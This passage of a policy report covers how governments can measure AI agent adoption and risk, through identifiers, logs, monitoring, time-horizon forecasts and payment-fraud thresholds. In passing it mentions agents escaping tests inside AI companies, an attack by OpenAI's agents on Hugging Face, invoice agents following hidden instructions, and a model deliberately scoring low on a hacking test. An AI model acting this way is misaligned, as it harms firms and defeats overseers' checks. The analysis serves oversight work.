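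Virkkunen's complaint about the missing overall picture does not settle the argument, because her main examples were agents that escaped from tests inside AI companies, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues are mostly concerned with agents in use by customers. The EU seems to have poor information about both. A duty to report on internal use, like California's, would help with agents inside AI companies, but tracking customers' agents requires information from the firms that use them.

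Governments need staff to read and check what companies send them. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 across six units, some of which promote AI rather than supervise it. METR had 30 staff for a much narrower job. Senior technical posts at the AI Office paid between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI and up to $340,000 at METR. An open letter summarised by Uuk argues that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments. These would help it check claims about models, but not claims about how customers use them.

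### Records made by agents and their hosts

Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to have ongoing visibility into how agents behave in practice. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) had set out three ways to get it: agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring.

An identifier shows whoever deals with an agent that it is an agent. It can also show which system the agent runs on and who is responsible for it. With an identifier, the bank that the invoice agent contacted could record the payment as an agent's and, if the agent misbehaved, find the firm responsible for it. If every agent had an identifier, a financial regulator could ask banks what share of payments agents make, which surveys and download counts cannot measure.

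An activity log records what an agent received, what it produced and which tools it called. If a payment went to the wrong account, an investigator could use the log to see whether the agent misread the invoice, followed instructions hidden in it, or had the wrong details from the start. A log can be very detailed or contain only the time and type of each action. More detail makes it easier to find the cause of a mistake but also exposes more about the user.

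Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and can stop one before it does damage. For example, a monitor might hold any payment to an account that the firm has never used before, whereas a log would help only after the money had gone. But a monitor has to work quickly and will block some legitimate payments, so someone needs to review its decisions.

Agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring all exist to some extent, mostly inside companies. ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, so a site can verify where they come from, but most products in the 2025 AI Agent Index publish no stable identifiers. Developers keep logs detailed enough for outside researchers to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic monitors its own agents in real time. Governments don't receive this data regularly. They usually see the records only if they ask, and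 they have to know what to ask for.

### Privacy, central control and private hardware

A full log of an agent that handles someone's mail would contain much of that person's mail. Collecting such logs would be a serious intrusion, and a government database of them would be an obvious target for thieves. A regulator rarely needs that much. Companies could keep detailed logs for a limited time, release them only through a legal process, and routinely report only totals. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because even a bare record of times and recipients can reveal a medical appointment or a source's contact with a journalist.

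Chan and colleagues also consider the concentration of power. If only a few large companies issued identifiers or ran monitors, they could learn about their rivals' customers and perhaps exclude smaller developers. A government with access to the same systems could use them to watch its critics. Open standards with several competing issuers would make such misuse harder, as would leaving logs with users or independent custodians. But data spread across many holders is harder to combine, so a country would need a common format before it could calculate totals.

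Agents on private hardware are the hardest to track. Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight model (one published for download) and switch off every log and identifier. Chan and colleagues consider using the services such an agent needs to get information about it. A bank could refuse payments from unidentified agents, and a cloud company could require information from customers who run agents on a large scale. This would work reasonably well for payments, because banks already have to identify their customers. It would work badly on ordinary websites, where an agent can pass for a person using a browser, and it would not help with an agent that works entirely offline. Technical records will therefore tend to cover law-abiding users well but miss many of the people a government most wants to find.

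### Singapore's framework and Australia's rule

Two governments have set out how organisations should oversee the agents they use. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, applies to any organisation that deploys agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance, decide which actions need a person's approval, test the agent before use, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards.

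Statement AGT.8 of the Australian Government's technical standard for agentic AI requires government agencies to continuously monitor each agent and how it interacts with its environment. Suggested checks include whether the agent stays within its permissions, whether its behaviour drifts from its goals, and whether anyone has tampered with its tools or memory. For example, if an agent is not allowed to delete emails or audit logs, the agency should watch closely for deletions. The standard also recommends that agencies set up a "control tower", a central system within the agency that shows which agents are running, what they cost and what risks they pose.

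Australia's approach will probably produce more data, because the monitoring is compulsory and a control tower would give each agency a current list of its agents. Singapore's could reach more of the economy, but only where firms choose to follow it.

Neither produces figures that a country can add up, because both leave the records with the organisation that runs the agent and neither sets common units. For example, one Australian agency might record 500,000 tool calls in a month while another records 20,000 completed cases, and adding them would not give a meaningful total. AGT.8 also makes most of its specific checks optional, so an agency that reports no permission breaches may not have looked for any.

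Australia could gather comparable figures on its agencies' AI agents fairly easily, because the agencies already have to collect much of the underlying information. Each month, every agency could send a central office the same few figures, such as the number of agents in use, the number of actions they took that changed something, the share of those actions that a person approved, and the number of actions that a safeguard stopped. Singapore would first have to persuade or require private firms to report.

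## How well do the indicators predict what comes next?

METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and forecasters often extend the trend to estimate when agents will manage a week's or a month's work. On a logarithmic scale exponential growth is a straight line, so a forecaster fits a line to past models and continues it. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, the time until it reaches H₁ is:

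time = d × log₂(H₁ / H₀)

The forecast needs only a starting value and a doubling time, but published doubling times for this one measure range from 89 to 196 days.

### Where the doubling times come from

The first three rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The fourth is AISI's own fit to METR's results.

| Doubling time | Period | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | From 2019 | 50% horizons, from the old task suite for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the new one for later models |
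| 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | From 2023 | 50% horizons, new suite |
| 89 days | From 2024 | 50% horizons, new suite; METR gives no interval |
| 4.2 months, or 4 with Claude Mythos Preview | From late 2024 | 80% horizons |

A long fitting period averages out more noise, but using one assumes that whatever drove progress in 2019 still drives it now. A short period reflects real changes sooner, but a single unusual model can skew the estimate more. METR's first suggestion that growth had sped up in 2024 was based on six data points, according to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* included the rest of the year's models and put it at about 3.5 months (107 days).

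The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. From 2023, it was 165 days on METR's old suite and 131 days on the new one. The new suite lowered the time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. A government that saw only the two doubling times might have thought that AI progress had sped up. Newer models have changed the result less. Poleg gives METR's fits to April 2026 as about 188 days overall and 129 days from 2023.

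The growth rate is also less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

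Fithian's finding that task difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes is a more serious problem for the fastest trend. On the new suite, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. More than two of those six doublings fell within the 2-to-30-minute range. Every further doubling will be above that range, where each one is harder to achieve.

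### A month of work

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings. The dates below are only arithmetic and do not constitute a forecast.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 131 days | 498 days | June 2027 |
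| 196 days | 745 days | February 2028 |

The starting value is just as uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so even with a doubling time fixed at four months, the projected date for month-long tasks could be anywhere from July 2026 to October 2027. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 3.4 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If that gap still holds, an 80% success rate on month-long tasks would come about 14 months after a 50% rate, in mid-2028.

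Nobody can yet tell which trend is right. The fastest would give a time horizon of about 120 hours by early December 2026 and the slowest about 35 hours, but the task suite behind both is unreliable above 16 hours.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. When AISI recalculated the newer estimate leaving out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This showed that no single past model determined the estimate, but it couldn't show whether future models would follow the trend. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't say whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster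 trend, partly because they passed nearly all of its longest tasks.

Panels of forecasters also expected slower progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) to predict METR's longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3 for the public and 3.5 for superforecasters, when the longest horizon at the time was 1.5 hours. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the 2019–2025 trend. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, had apparently passed all three medians, as Naam reads its horizon off METR's chart as about 4 hours.

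In their median forecasts, the same panels expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) and 2037 (the public). Eight hours is one more doubling from four hours, so these forecasts now look late, although they refer only to a score on METR's tasks.

Some forecasts may now be impossible to check. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that the old trend implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing the models released in February, she guessed that it would be over 100 hours, but she doubted that her colleagues could build tasks long enough to measure it.

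The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has erred in both directions. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research during 2027. When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been 58% to 66% as fast as predicted, depending on how it combined the predictions. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, for example, rose more slowly than the scenario had predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also gives a median of 84% across individual predictions, which the group considers a worse guide. The group calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeover of research would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later still once growth in computing power slowed.

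Then the group's forecasts turned out too slow. In August 2026, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would prefer having only AI researchers to having the world's best human researchers without AI.

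The new dates depend heavily on one assessment, and most of its key evidence is secret. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, part of the apparent acceleration comes from METR's choice of comparison period.

The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its predictions a year later, has a longer record. It counts 33 of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Safe and bold predictions count equally in this tally, so it gives little indication of how much to trust the next prediction.

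### Why adoption is harder to predict

A benchmark score can jump on the day a better model comes out, but deployment can take longer. Before a firm can use the model to pay its invoices, it has to be able to afford the model, trust it, comply with the law and connect the model to the firm's accounts. A delay in any of these postpones the whole project.

Costs can change quickly. A run of AISI's hardest cyber range was about 60% cheaper with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra, so a use that is too expensive in one quarter may be affordable in the next. Trust takes longer to build, because a firm needs evidence from its own work. If an agent makes 300 payments without an error in a pilot, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials). To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need 3,000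 payments without an error. At 100 payments a month, that would take two and a half years, and several new models may be released in that time.

Laws follow a political timetable, so nobody could have predicted from capability trends that the EU would postpone the legal duties for high-risk systems. Integrating an agent can also require changes to people's jobs. If the agent makes payments, for example, somebody has to decide who checks them and who answers for a wrong one. Even in programming, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, code that passes its tests may break unwritten rules that colleagues expect it to follow.

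A share of firms cannot exceed 100%, whereas a time horizon can keep doubling, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve to adoption. About 18% of US firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and 22% in July 2026. An S-curve through those two points reaches 50% in mid-2029, and a straight line reaches it in 2030. If each survey were off by one percentage point and the true figures were 19% and 21%, the S-curve would reach 50% in late 2032, about three years later. These figures cover all AI, not only agents.

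### Do tools or developers' own use come first?

The supply of public tools and AI developers' use of their own agents might both give early warning of wider adoption. Stein proposes the supply of tools as a leading indicator, but the evidence so far is a single example.

Developers' internal data seem to provide early evidence of capability. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Progress appears to be accelerating when the internal models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could instead argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

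It is much less clear whether internal use also predicts adoption elsewhere. An AI company has staff who are experts in AI and cheap access to its own models, and much of its work is code that a program can test. A hospital has none of these advantages, so it could adopt agents years later or use them quite differently.

To settle the question, researchers would need monthly figures for each sector on published tools, developers' internal use and the share of organisations that let agents take actions. They could then fit:

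A(t + k) = a + b × A(t) + c × T(t)

Here A is adoption, T is the number of tools and k is the lead in months. The number of tools would be a useful leading indicator if including it made forecasts more accurate for months left out of the fit. Researchers should repeat the test with internal use in place of tools. They should also test whether adoption predicts the number of tools, because developers may build tools for sectors that have already adopted agents. They should follow every new type of tool for about a year, including those that never reach a mainstream product. No country publishes the adoption series that these tests need. With two years of data and a six-month lead, each sector would provide only 18 pairs of months, so the first results would be weak.

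Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer another indicator, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They prefer it partly because nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would amount to full automation. They extrapolate uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means no effect. Uplift is closer to the outcome of interest but harder to measure. The group's earlier forecast of uplift scored badly, and METR regards Anthropic employees' informal estimates of their own speed-up as very weak evidence.

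OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as an indicator. It measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. METR's time horizon rose about ninetyfold between those two models, so a regulator who tracked only perplexity would have missed nearly all of that increase.

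### Will the trend continue?

Lifland and colleagues expect progress to accelerate. Their extrapolation from Anthropic's automation levels gives a date of late 2027, and the one from staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. Their fuller model, which includes AI's effect on research, gives earlier dates. The methods share some evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it seems. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion.

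Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. The magazine notes that such short timescales are outliers even among people who worry about extreme risks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz calls the recent updates broadly right but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

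Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will automate AI research sooner than he thought, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up is evidence against a chip shortage stopping such gains immediately, but not against one limiting them later. *METR time horizons now 10x year* expects slower growth because developers have recently increased spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) very fast, and cannot continue to do so once it is a large part of their computing budget.

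Naam makes the strongest case against extending the trend to real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tasks and tools. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up, but training compute is only one of the inputs.

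The disagreement depends largely on whether the gap between tests and real work is constant. Naam's 33-fold gap for OpenAI is about five doublings. If the gap stayed the same and the doubling time were four months, real work would trail the benchmark trend by about 20 months, and the fast forecasts would be early by less than two years. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. But June to October is a short period for fitting a trend, and OpenAI changed its method in November. I think the safer forecast for 2027 is continued fast growth on tasks that a program can check, while the evidence for messier work is too thin to support a date.

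## How does a government turn indicators into a risk assessment?

A government can prepare for harm from agents without a reliable forecast of when they will manage a month's work. It has to decide which harm it wants to prevent, find out how close the conditions for that harm are, and settle in advance what it will do as they get closer. In practice this takes six steps:

1. Write a specific harm scenario.
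2. List the conditions that the scenario needs.
3. Give each condition an indicator.
4. Set a threshold for each indicator in advance.
5. Give each threshold an action and an owner.
6. Review the assessment on a fixed date and after any surprise.

Payments are a good example because AISI already tracks agents' payment tools with the Bank of England. According to Munday's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, the Bank's legal responsibilities include operating and overseeing payment systems, so it could act on what the tracking finds.

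### A scenario for payments

"Agents could threaten financial stability" is too vague to assess, because nobody could say whether it had happened. An invented but more useful version might read:

> On one working day in 2027, criminals send invoices with the same hidden instruction to thousands of British firms. Invoice agents that run on one popular model follow the instruction and pay £50 million into the criminals' accounts, of which the firms recover less than half.

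This scenario specifies the victims, the mechanism, the size of the loss and a date. A regulator would write several such scenarios, since different harms have different causes. Stein mentions agents that all withdraw deposits at once and cause a bank run. In her speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) worries that trading agents could respond alike to the same trigger and worsen a market panic.

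The invoice scenario needs five conditions.

| Condition | Possible indicator | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can make payments | Number of public MCP servers with payment tools | Anyone who collects it |
| Firms let agents pay without approval | Share of business payments, by value, that agents make with no person approving them | Banks and firms |
| Many agents share a weakness | Share of those payments that depend on the most popular model | Firms and model developers |
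| Hidden instructions work | Share of attempts that succeed against current agents in tests | AISI and other testers |
| Banks neither stop nor recover the money | Share of planted fraudulent payments that get through | Banks, in tests run by a regulator |

This scenario requires all five conditions to hold at once. If banks stopped every fraudulent payment, it could not happen even if the number of payment tools grew tenfold. The table also shows that only the number of public tools has a published monthly series, so a government knows less about the other four.

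The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) covers about half of the procedure. In it, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, identifies four sources of risk from AI and the information available on each. For AI in trading, for example, it lists a survey of firms, conversations with traders and supervisors, and data on market volatility. The committee wants monitoring to show when new safeguards become appropriate, but it gives no thresholds.

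### Indicators of risk and indicators of control

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes key risk indicators, which are proxies for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, from key control indicators, which are proxies for how well the safeguards work. In the payment scenario, the value of unapproved agent payments is a risk indicator, and the share of planted fraudulent payments that banks stop is a control indicator.

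Some figures depend on both how often criminals attack and how well defences work. If banks report that they blocked twice as many fraudulent agent payments as last year, criminals may have tried twice as often or the banks' filters may have improved. A regulator can avoid this problem by planting test payments, because it knows how many it sent.

Campos and colleagues pair risk indicators with control indicators in if-then rules. They start from a risk tolerance, the most risk society will accept. If a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the matching control indicator must reach its own threshold, or development stops. In their fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, its developer must meet a set level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

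Any two of the three quantities determine the third, which simple arithmetic can show for payments. Let V be the yearly value of unapproved agent payments, a the share of that value that criminals would divert if nobody intervened, and c the share of diverted money that banks stop or recover. The yearly loss is V × a × (1 − c). To keep it below a tolerance T, banks need:

c ≥ 1 − T / (V × a)

Suppose that T is £5 million and a is 0.1%. These values are invented, but they show how the requirement changes as use grows:

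- With £10 billion of agent payments, banks must stop or recover 50% of the diverted money.
- With £50 billion, they must stop or recover 90%.
- With £100 billion, they must stop or recover 95%.

Banks that achieved 90% would meet the tolerance at £50 billion, but at £100 billion the loss would be £10 million, twice the tolerance, even though their controls had not got worse. A regulator that watched only the control indicator would miss the increase in losses.

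Campos and colleagues wrote their framework for AI developers, but they think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. In aviation, the US regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, and manufacturers have to meet it. Campos and colleagues admit that linking a model's capabilities to a quantity of harm is still difficult. It is easier for payments than for most cases because the losses are in pounds. Where harm is harder to quantify, they suggest describing it in words and limiting its probability, for example to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

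Developers' own rules can be too vague for outsiders to tell whether they have been followed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising "rigorous security protocols" for its most capable models without defining "rigorous".

### What the payment-tool count supports

On AISI's website, Stein reports that public MCP servers able to execute payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 in January 2026. At that rate, the number doubled about every 2.6 months. The figures in his full paper, 47 in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, give the same rate. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, which an agent can send directly and the payer may be unable to recover.

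The count is good evidence that developers have many more ways to connect an agent to a payment system. It may also give some warning. Stein notes that a server for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April.

The growth in payment servers is weaker evidence that developers have turned towards payments in particular. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of payment servers grew about 34-fold and the number of all public tools about 36-fold. The comparison mixes servers with tools, but it suggests that payment servers mostly grew in line with public tools overall.

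Even the number of servers is uncertain. Stein had a language model rate each server from 0 to 4. Level 0 has nothing to do with payments, level 1 only shows information such as past payments, level 2 creates payment links, level 3 pays through a company such as PayPal, and level 4 pays directly, such as by transferring cryptocurrency. In the text, Stein describes the 1,578 as servers that can execute payments, but in his chart caption he describes servers with any payment tools, which could include levels 1 and 2. A regulator should count only levels 3 and 4.

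Six people who checked the ratings agreed with the model 83% of the time. Most servers have nothing to do with payments, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the model wrongly put 2% of the other 17,800 or so servers in the payment group, that would add about 360 servers, more than a fifth of the group's total.

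A count of public tools like this one doesn't measure how many payments agents make or how much money people lose. In June 2026, Breeden said that consumers and merchants had so far mostly used agents for recommendations and still made the payments themselves. Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI, but that figure could include firms that use agents only for research.

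### What else a financial regulator needs

Stein suggests that a financial monitor should track agents' share of all transactions, whether their activity is concentrated in particular markets or at particular times, whether agents act alike, and early signs of stress that agents have caused. For the invoice scenario, a regulator would also need:

- the share of agent payments that a person approved, and how many payments that person approved at once
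- the share that went to a payee the firm had never paid before
- the share sent by a method that the bank cannot reverse
- the model behind each agent
- losses, recoveries and near misses

Simulations can help where there are no real data yet. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that when a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, the Bank disagreed and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations. Breeden adds that the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to find out which features of trading agents make them herd. A simulation can show that herding is possible, but its results depend on how well the simulated market resembles a real one.

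Authorities also collect data too rarely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reported on a survey of its members. Fewer than half of the responding authorities collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. The number of payment servers grew 26-fold in a year, so an annual survey that began in January 2025 would have missed nearly all of that growth until it was over. There is no evidence that agent payments are growing that fast, but an authority with only annual data could not rule it out.

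More frequent surveys cost firms and regulators money. The Financial Stability Board reports that some authorities suggested cutting surveys to a few valuable questions, and it proposes adding questions to reports that firms already file. Firms would also need common definitions, because some describe a model they bought and then modified as a third-party model, while others call it their own. Without common definitions, a regulator could not calculate how many payments depend on the same model.

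### Thresholds, actions and owners

The thresholds below are purely illustrative. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is the UK's regulator of financial firms.

| Indicator | Illustrative threshold | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public payment servers | Number doubles within six months | Ask the largest banks and payment firms what they are seeing | Bank of England |
| Unapproved agent payments | 0.5% of business payments by value | Collect monthly figures from banks | FCA |
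| Dependence on one model | Half of unapproved agent payments | Rehearse a day on which that model fails | Bank of England |
| Success of hidden instructions in tests | 5% against any widely used model | Warn banks and ask the developer for a repair | AISI |
| Planted fraudulent payments stopped or recovered | Under 90% in two consecutive tests | Hold agents' payments to new payees until a person approves them | FCA |

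Payment servers passed the first threshold in 2025. Triggering the first action then would have been acceptable, because it only involves asking questions. The last action would delay many legitimate payments, so it requires direct evidence that banks' controls are failing.

Each risk's owner should be a named official within the authority. Campos and colleagues recommend that the people who make decisions about a risk be separate from those who advise on and challenge those decisions. They also recommend a risk register that records each risk's owner, its level with and without safeguards, its paired thresholds and the plan for dealing with it.

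Some actions take so long that the thresholds for starting them have to come early. HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation* covers payments that agents make on behalf of people and businesses. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom consultation on modernisation of payments regulation* (2026) explains that the Treasury is asking whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments still fit. If new liability rules took two years to pass and work on them started only after large losses, the rules would arrive two years after those losses.

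Without a threshold, officials have to decide what counts as serious after they have seen the figures, when banks, developers and ministers all have a stake in the answer. Critics often point out that any threshold is arbitrary and that this year's number will be out of date by next year. A regulator can change the threshold, provided that it does so before the next figures arrive and publishes its reasons.

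Reviews should also check whether each indicator still measures its condition. For example, if agents started writing their own tools, the number of public payment servers could fall even as agents made more payments, so a fall in that number alone should never cancel an alert.

### Three existing schemes

| Scheme | What counts as a warning | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in an area such as cybersecurity | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards, restricted access or a pause |
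| Systemic risk under the EU's AI Act | Training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, or the model meets other criteria | The European Commission | Legal duties to assess, reduce and report risks |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Experts' reading of the published evidence | Its chair and writers decide the content; each government decides how to respond | Nothing automatic |

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September. Many public consultations take longer than the roughly seven months between those dates, but the interval doesn't show how fast capabilities grew, because OpenAI never measured the distance between the two levels. Two days after the Critical classification, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers with its advanced hacking abilities restricted.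 OpenAI knows its models best and can act within hours, but it also profits from a release, and it decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient.

The EU's main criterion is much easier to verify. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. When deciding whether to do so, the Commission can consider benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of business users. Training compute is known before release and is hard to dispute, but it doesn't account for the tools that firms later connect to the model.

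The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, sets no thresholds and makes no policy recommendations. That makes it useful for conditions that have no good indicator, and a government can cite it without relying on a developer's account. But it came out in February, before the Hugging Face attack and Astra, so a government that waited for the next edition would have missed the year's most important warnings.

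None of the three would give reliable warning of the invoice scenario. OpenAI and the EU both classify models, but the danger here comes mostly from how thousands of firms use a model that may have passed its threshold long before. A financial regulator therefore needs its own thresholds.

### False alarms and missed warnings

In an invented example, 500 firms let agents make payments, and 10 of them have a serious flaw in their controls. The regulator can choose a strict threshold or a sensitive one, which flags most flawed firms but also many sound ones. A missed flaw costs £1 million, and acting on a flagged firm prevents that loss.

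| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed firms flagged | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Sound firms flagged | 49 of 490 | 5 of 490 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 14% | 50% |
| Total cost if the action is a £20,000 inspection | £3.1 million | £5.2 million |
| Total cost if the action is a £200,000 suspension | £13.4 million | £7.0 million |

With the sensitive threshold, six out of seven alarms are false, but it is still cheaper than the strict threshold if the regulator only inspects the firms. If the regulator suspends their agents, the strict threshold is cheaper. The two thresholds cost the same when the action costs about £64,000 per firm. The more expensive the action, the stricter its threshold should be, which is why the illustrative scheme begins with questions and ends with held payments.

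The choice of threshold also depends on the size of the harm. If a missed flaw cost £10 million, the sensitive threshold would be cheaper even for suspensions, at £31 million compared with £52 million. The Bank of England faces this choice with trading agents, for which Breeden says it is exploring market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches. A false alarm would halt a working market, but a missed warning could let a crash spread.

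Staff who have investigated dozens of sound firms because of false alarms may also stop taking alarms seriously, which the table does not account for. Telling them in advance that about one alarm in seven will be real should help.

### Why a single index can mislead

Ministers often want one number, but an average can hide a condition that is getting worse. Suppose a regulator scores each of the five conditions from 0 to 100, where 100 is most dangerous, and publishes the average. In the first year, every score is 50. In the second, four scores fall to 40, but the score for banks' failure to stop fraudulent payments rises to 90. The average is still 50, although the last defence against fraud is nearly gone.

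An average also treats the conditions as interchangeable, even though the scenario needs all of them. If banks' controls were perfect, giving a score of 0, and the other four scores were 100, the average would be 80 even though the scenario could not happen. Multiplying the scores would fix that case, but falls in some scores could still offset a large rise in another.

Weighting can also hide important failures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* combines many separate scores. Half of the containment score depends on whether a developer follows the central if-then rule of matching its containment measures to its risk thresholds. Containment makes up 35% of the score for control indicators, which makes up 30% of a broader category. A developer that ignored the rule would lose only about 5 points out of 100 in that category.

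Campos and colleagues want developers to summarise the combined effect of their safeguards in one figure, so that people can see how much each safeguard helps. This works if the figure is a measured result, such as the share of planted payments that get past every safeguard, which has a clear meaning and needs no weights. An index can also serve as a headline if the regulator publishes the components beside it and bases its actions on the components. The Financial Stability Board likewise advises authorities to consider a range of indicators together, and warns that totals dominated by small firms can obscure how much the largest institutions use AI.

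The people a regulator measures will adapt to whichever measure it chooses. If banks have to report agent payments that no person approved, a firm can have a clerk approve 500 at a time with one click. If agents need approval for payments above £10,000, an agent can split a £30,000 invoice into four. A developer whose model must stay below a certain score on a hacking test has a reason to make the model do badly on that test, and the lower score may not mean the model is any less able to hack.

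A regulator can make indicators harder to game by measuring results that are difficult to fake, such as money lost, and by comparing firms' reports with banks' records. It can also publish the standard but keep changing the test. Firms can still prepare, because the standard tells them what they have to achieve. For example, a bank that must stop 90% of fraudulent payments can work towards that target without knowing which invoices the regulator planted.

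## How can a country or region assess its own exposure?

A test result from AISI or METR applies wherever people can get the model, but the risk differs from place to place. Exposure is how much harm a country, sector or population would suffer if agents failed or people misused them. It depends on how much people use agents, which sectors and languages they use them in, who supplies the agents, and how well the authorities can respond. Low use alone does not make a country safe, because an agent can attack systems in a country where nobody uses it. In the July attack, for example, OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face, which was not acting as OpenAI's customer.

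### Use

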